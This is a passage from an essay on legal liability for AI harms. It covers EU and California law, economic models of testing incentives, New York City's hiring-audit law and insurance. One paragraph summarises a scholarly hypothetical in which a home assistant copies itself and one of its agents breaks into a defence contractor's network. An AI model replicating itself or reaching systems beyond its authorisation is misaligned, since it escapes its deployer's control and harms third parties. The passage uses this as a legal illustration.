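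When regulators set a fine, they must also consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent. The maximum for a company is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but no fine under the manipulation ban appears to be public yet. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so its broad reading of "purposefully" remains untested.

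### California removes an excuse

California's AB 316 bars only one defense. When someone sues a person or company that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that someone else was at fault.

The law therefore removes one defence but doesn't choose between effects-based and intent-based standards. Suppose a landlord's AI agent emails a tenant's medical records to the whole building. If the tenant sues for negligence, the landlord can't avoid liability by saying that the agent acted on its own. But he can argue that he limited the agent's access sensibly and couldn't have foreseen the mistake. A politician suing for defamation would still have to prove actual malice, because removing the defence doesn't establish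 the deployer's state of mind.

That is a sensible rule for learned systems, but it may change few results, because American courts seldom accepted the argument before. AB 316 creates no agency and no fine. It will matter only when defendants raise the argument in civil cases, and no appellate court appears to have interpreted it yet.

### Defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to strict liability. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive is less strict than liability for all harm caused, because a product can cause harm without being defective.

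Several clauses are well suited to products whose behaviour is learned. When judging safety, a court must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

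Manufacturers can avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control, though individual countries may restrict this defence. A defect counts as discoverable even if the company's own engineers did not know about it, so published research on reward-seeking and similar problems makes the defence harder to use.

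The directive won't help most of the people in the discrimination and pricing cases, because it doesn't cover discrimination or financial loss alone. It covers death, injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. It places liability mainly on manufacturers and importers. A hospital that only uses a diagnostic system would not normally be liable, though a company that substantially modified the system could be treated as its manufacturer.

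EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and no one has yet won a case under the new one. In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to sue careless deployers, partly by letting courts presume that the deployer's fault had caused an AI system's output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so people harmed by a deployer's carelessness rely mostly on each country's ordinary negligence rules.

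## How would each standard change what deployers do?

Legal standards affect even firms that never go to court, because managers consider possible claims when deciding what to test, buy or switch off. For example, a firm might be about to deploy a model that has a 10 percent chance of causing $5 million of harm to others. A $200,000 test would find most faults in time to fix them, cutting that chance to 2 percent. The test is worth running because it prevents $400,000 of expected harm for $200,000, but the firm's own costs depend on the law.

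| Standard | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Reasonable care, if testing counts as care | $500,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Intent | $0 | $200,000 | No |
| Strict liability, if one harm in five leads to a successful claim | $100,000 | $220,000 | No |
| Reasonable care, if one harm in five leads to a successful claim | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |

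Under strict liability, a firm that tests still pays for the remaining 2 percent risk, which adds $100,000 to the cost of the test. Under the care standard, it pays only for the test, because it has done what the law requires. Under the intent standard, a firm pays nothing as long as nobody at the firm wants the harm or knows about it.

The figures leave out legal fees and assume that the firm cares only about average costs. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the same simplifications to isolate the incentives that the two rules create. A disparate impact rule works much like strict liability in this example, except that the firm can avoid paying by justifying its model. This makes testing more valuable, because the results may support the justification.

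### Staying ignorant

An intent standard can discourage a firm from testing for faults. If a test finds a fault that would cost $1 million to fix, the managers must either spend the money or knowingly leave the fault in place, and the test report may later become evidence of intent. A firm that never commissions the test avoids both the choice and the evidence.

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for American patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that the company could not claim ignorance of the patent.

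Both conditions limit the doctrine. A 10 percent chance of harm is not a high probability, so the firm in the example could know its risk exactly, skip the test and still not be wilfully blind. Failing to test may not count as a deliberate step either, though cancelling a test after a worrying pilot probably would. The doctrine also substitutes only for proof of knowledge, so it doesn't help a claimant who has to prove purpose, as in a disparate treatment case.

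A recklessness rule would reach further, since a jury might well think it unjustifiable to run a 10 percent risk of a $5 million harm to save $200,000. But the claimant would still have to show that someone at the firm was aware of the risk. The rule would therefore still reward ignorance, but to benefit, a firm would have to avoid estimating the risk, not just skip the test.

### When most victims never find out

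The last two rows of the table matter because people harmed by a model often don't know it. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and the applicants suing Workday have struggled to get the records that would reveal a pattern. Under strict liability, the firm in the example tests only if more than 50 percent of harms lead to successful claims. Under the care standard, the threshold is 40 percent, because testing removes all of the firm's liability rather than most of it, as under strict liability.

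AI agents may make detection even harder. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that copies itself seventeen times and consults other companies' agents to speed up an internet connection. Along the way, an agent gets into a defence contractor's network. Three months later, nobody can establish which agent authorised this, and some of the agents no longer exist. The article proposes a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people, with a digital certificate attached to everything it does. This would help trace a stray agent, though it would do little for the job applicant, who knows which firm rejected her but not why.

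One remedy is to award larger damages in the claims that succeed. Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) argues that courts should ordinarily award extra damages if and only if an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If only one harm in five leads to a successful claim, an award of $25 million brings the untested model's expected cost back to $500,000.

*Deterrence and Damages* replies that multiplying damages in this way is almost never necessary, because smaller awards can often deter just as well. The example partly supports this. Any award above $10 million would make the test worth running under the care standard, and the threshold under strict liability is $12.5 million. But a strictly liable firm that faced only the smaller award would still pay for less harm than its model caused, which matters when it decides whether to deploy the model at all.

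Title VII, by contrast, allows punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. It caps the combined total of punitive damages and compensation for distress and similar harms at $300,000 per claimant, even for the largest employers. The economic case for larger awards is strongest when discrimination results from a proxy that nobody chose and hardly any applicant could detect, but Title VII allows no punitive damages in that situation.

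The other remedy is to require the test directly and fine firms that skip it. A regulator can fine a firm even if no victim discovers the harm, but it has to check whether the firm ran the test.

### How many systems get deployed

*Sharing Residual Liability* points out that even a careful driver has some accidents, and that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have one as someone who drives 1,000. A negligence rule makes people drive carefully but doesn't charge them for the accidents that careful driving still causes, so they have too little reason to drive less. Strict liability charges them for those accidents too, so it affects both how carefully people act and how much they do. Shavell's 1980 article is best known for this distinction between care and activity level.

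Suppose that using the model in the example is worth $250,000 to the firm. Under the care standard, the firm tests the model, deploys it and gains $50,000. Under strict liability it would lose $50,000, so it doesn't deploy the model. If nobody else benefits from the model, not deploying it is the right result, because the test and the remaining harm together cost $300,000.

The result changes if other people benefit in ways the firm can't charge for. For instance, a hiring model might pick out good applicants whom a prejudiced manager would have rejected. If that were worth $150,000 to those applicants, the deployment would do more good than harm, but strict liability would still prevent it.

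Ayres and Balkin want the law to make companies bear the cost of the risks they create, including through "their choices to use AI in the first place". The reasonableness standard they mostly recommend is poorly suited to judging those choices. A court can judge whether a firm tested a model properly, but it would struggle to say that a reasonable firm would have used the model at 100 sites rather than 1,000.

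Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the second condition is an error. That condition would exclude most of the systems discussed here, since screening software is now common. Excluding a widely used model seems backwards, because its remaining harm grows with every new customer.

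### What an effects test costs a careful firm

The same calculation also supports an argument against effects tests. Suppose a firm's model produces a gap between groups but accurately measures people's ability to do the job. A claimant sues with a 5 percent chance of winning $5 million, and defending the case would cost $600,000. The firm's expected cost of going to trial is $850,000, so it is better off settling for any smaller amount, even though it would probably win at trial.

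If the firm expects such a claim every two years, the model costs it $425,000 a year, so a model that saves $400,000 a year is not worth keeping. The firm may instead adjust its results by group, as those who raise the quota objection predict, if that is cheaper than proving its model sound. An intent test avoids most of these costs because far fewer claims would begin.

A firm that drops its model still needs another way to choose people. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), Autor and Scarborough studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced informal interviews with a computerised test. Minority applicants scored worse on the test, but the stores hired as many of them as before, and the new employees stayed at least 10 percent longer. If fear of a lawsuit had stopped the retailer from adopting the test, it would have kept hiring people who left sooner, without helping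 minority applicants as a group. Under *Teal*, the retailer couldn't have defended the test by pointing to its unchanged minority hiring, though the longer stays would have been good evidence that the test was job-related.

These costs depend largely on how quickly judges dismiss weak claims. If the firm could end the case early for $50,000, its expected cost would fall to at most $300,000, even with the same chance of losing. Judges could also reduce the cost by accepting a sound validation study early in the case, which would give firms another reason to do one.

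### New York City's experiment

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual audits of automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must compare the tool's results by sex and race, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law requires testing and disclosure but doesn't forbid any particular result, so it is not itself an effects-based rule.

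In late 2023, researchers sent 155 students to look for the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

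These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. So two employers using the same model can have different duties. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes that an employer falls outside the law if human managers play the predominant role.

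Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the four-fifths guideline. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the guideline, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A lawyer might well advise against publishing, because a published gap could help a claimant in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fine.

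*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, found worse results. The researchers collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference comes from the counting method, since a single low ratio puts a whole audit in that group. Still, the finding shows that many employers published unflattering numbers, though the researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

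The audits were often poor. Of the 116, 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 percent. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which could reveal nothing about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also leave open whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

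Employers had little reason to fear a penalty. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, and the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. In the invented example, where one harm in five leads to a claim, the firm saves $100,000 to $120,000 by not testing. A $547,500 fine would outweigh those savings only if the firm had at least about a one-in-five chance of paying it.

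The state comptroller's December 2025 audit helps explain why. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the agency. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their audits under privilege, the protection that kept Workday's test data from the applicants.

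A few employers still responded to the law by avoiding the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. The law thus discouraged some use of the tools but produced few audits. This is poor evidence against audit duties in general, because employers could opt out and the city hardly checked.

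The city may soon provide a better test. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a new research division, whose commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The paper advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

### When enforcement of discrimination law changes

There is less evidence on how firms respond to effects-based enforcement itself. The federal retreat that began in 2025 is too recent for a good study of employers' or lenders' conduct. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 changed the rules on damages and jury trials along with those on disparate impact, so the effects of each change are hard to separate.

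The closest useful evidence comes from federal contractors, which had to monitor their workforces and set goals for hiring minorities. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller compared workplaces before and after they became contractors, and again after they stopped. Five years after the duty began, the Black share of a workplace's employees had risen by 0.8 percentage points on average. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the duty ended. Miller argues that this was partly because employers had invested in better ways of screening applicants.

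If firms respond to disparate impact rules as contractors did to theirs, those that have already built testing teams may keep using them for a while, and the federal retreat will mainly affect firms that haven't built them. But the comparison is loose, because contractors had to set goals as well as measure results. A hiring model also needs retesting whenever its developer updates it, whereas a better interview method may last for years.

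### When the deployer bought the system

The example assumed that the firm could fix what it found. Most employers that use automated hiring tools lease them from companies that train and maintain the models, according to *Null Compliance*. If the same $200,000 test reduced such an employer's risk from 10 percent to only 7, it would prevent $150,000 of expected harm, so skipping it would be sensible even under strict liability.

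Strict liability could still have an effect through the price of the model. An employer that expects to pay for all the harm should be willing to pay up to $400,000 more for a model whose risk is 2 percent instead of 10 percent. A developer with 50 customers could run the test once, at a cost of $4,000 per customer. This works only if buyers can tell a tested model from an untested one and can buy from another developer, and a small employer often can't do either.

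Under a care standard, the court would judge an employer by what a buyer can do, such as comparing products, choosing the cut-off score, watching selection rates and suspending a tool that goes wrong. An employer that did all this would not be liable for a hidden fault in the tool's training, so the victim would need a claim against the developer. New York City's law puts duties only on employers and gives the victim no such claim. State bills described by Fisher Phillips would let applicants sue developers and vendors too.

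A vendor's audit only partly replaces the buyer's own checks. The city lets employers pool their data, so an audit may contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it. Since employers set different cut-offs, a tool that passes on the pooled data can still produce a large gap at one company.

Contracts can move the cost to whoever is better able to prevent the harm. A buyer can ask the developer to share its test results, announce updates, keep old versions of the model available and pay for claims caused by the model's design. Large AI companies already indemnify many business customers against copyright claims. For other claims, software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If the employer pays $100,000 a year, that limit is about 2 percent of a $5 million loss.

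Such a cap also weakens the developer's incentive to test. Testing lowers its expected payment to each customer by only $8,000, which is 8 percent of $100,000. With 20 customers, testing would save the developer $160,000, which is less than the test costs, so it would skip the test. With 50 customers, testing would save $400,000, and the developer would run it. A popular product may therefore be safer than a niche one under the same contract.

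Insurance can give a strictly liable firm the incentive to test that it otherwise lacks, if the insurer checks whether the model has been tested. Ignoring overheads, the insurer would charge $500,000 to cover a firm with an untested model and $100,000 to cover one with a tested model, so spending $200,000 on testing would cut the firm's premium by $400,000. If the insurer can't tell which models have been tested and charges every firm the same, the firm has no reason to test. Under an intent standard, insurance does little to encourage testing, because many American states don't allow it to cover deliberate wrongdoing and a firm that stays ignorant has hardly any risk of liability to insure.

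The market for AI insurance is still developing. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling policies that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did when first assessed, so someone has to assess the tool first. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. A small firm with such an exclusion and a capped indemnity would bear almost all of a $5 million loss itself. If the firm had only $1 million, its expected loss without the test would be $100,000, and testing would not save it money even under strict liability with certain detection.
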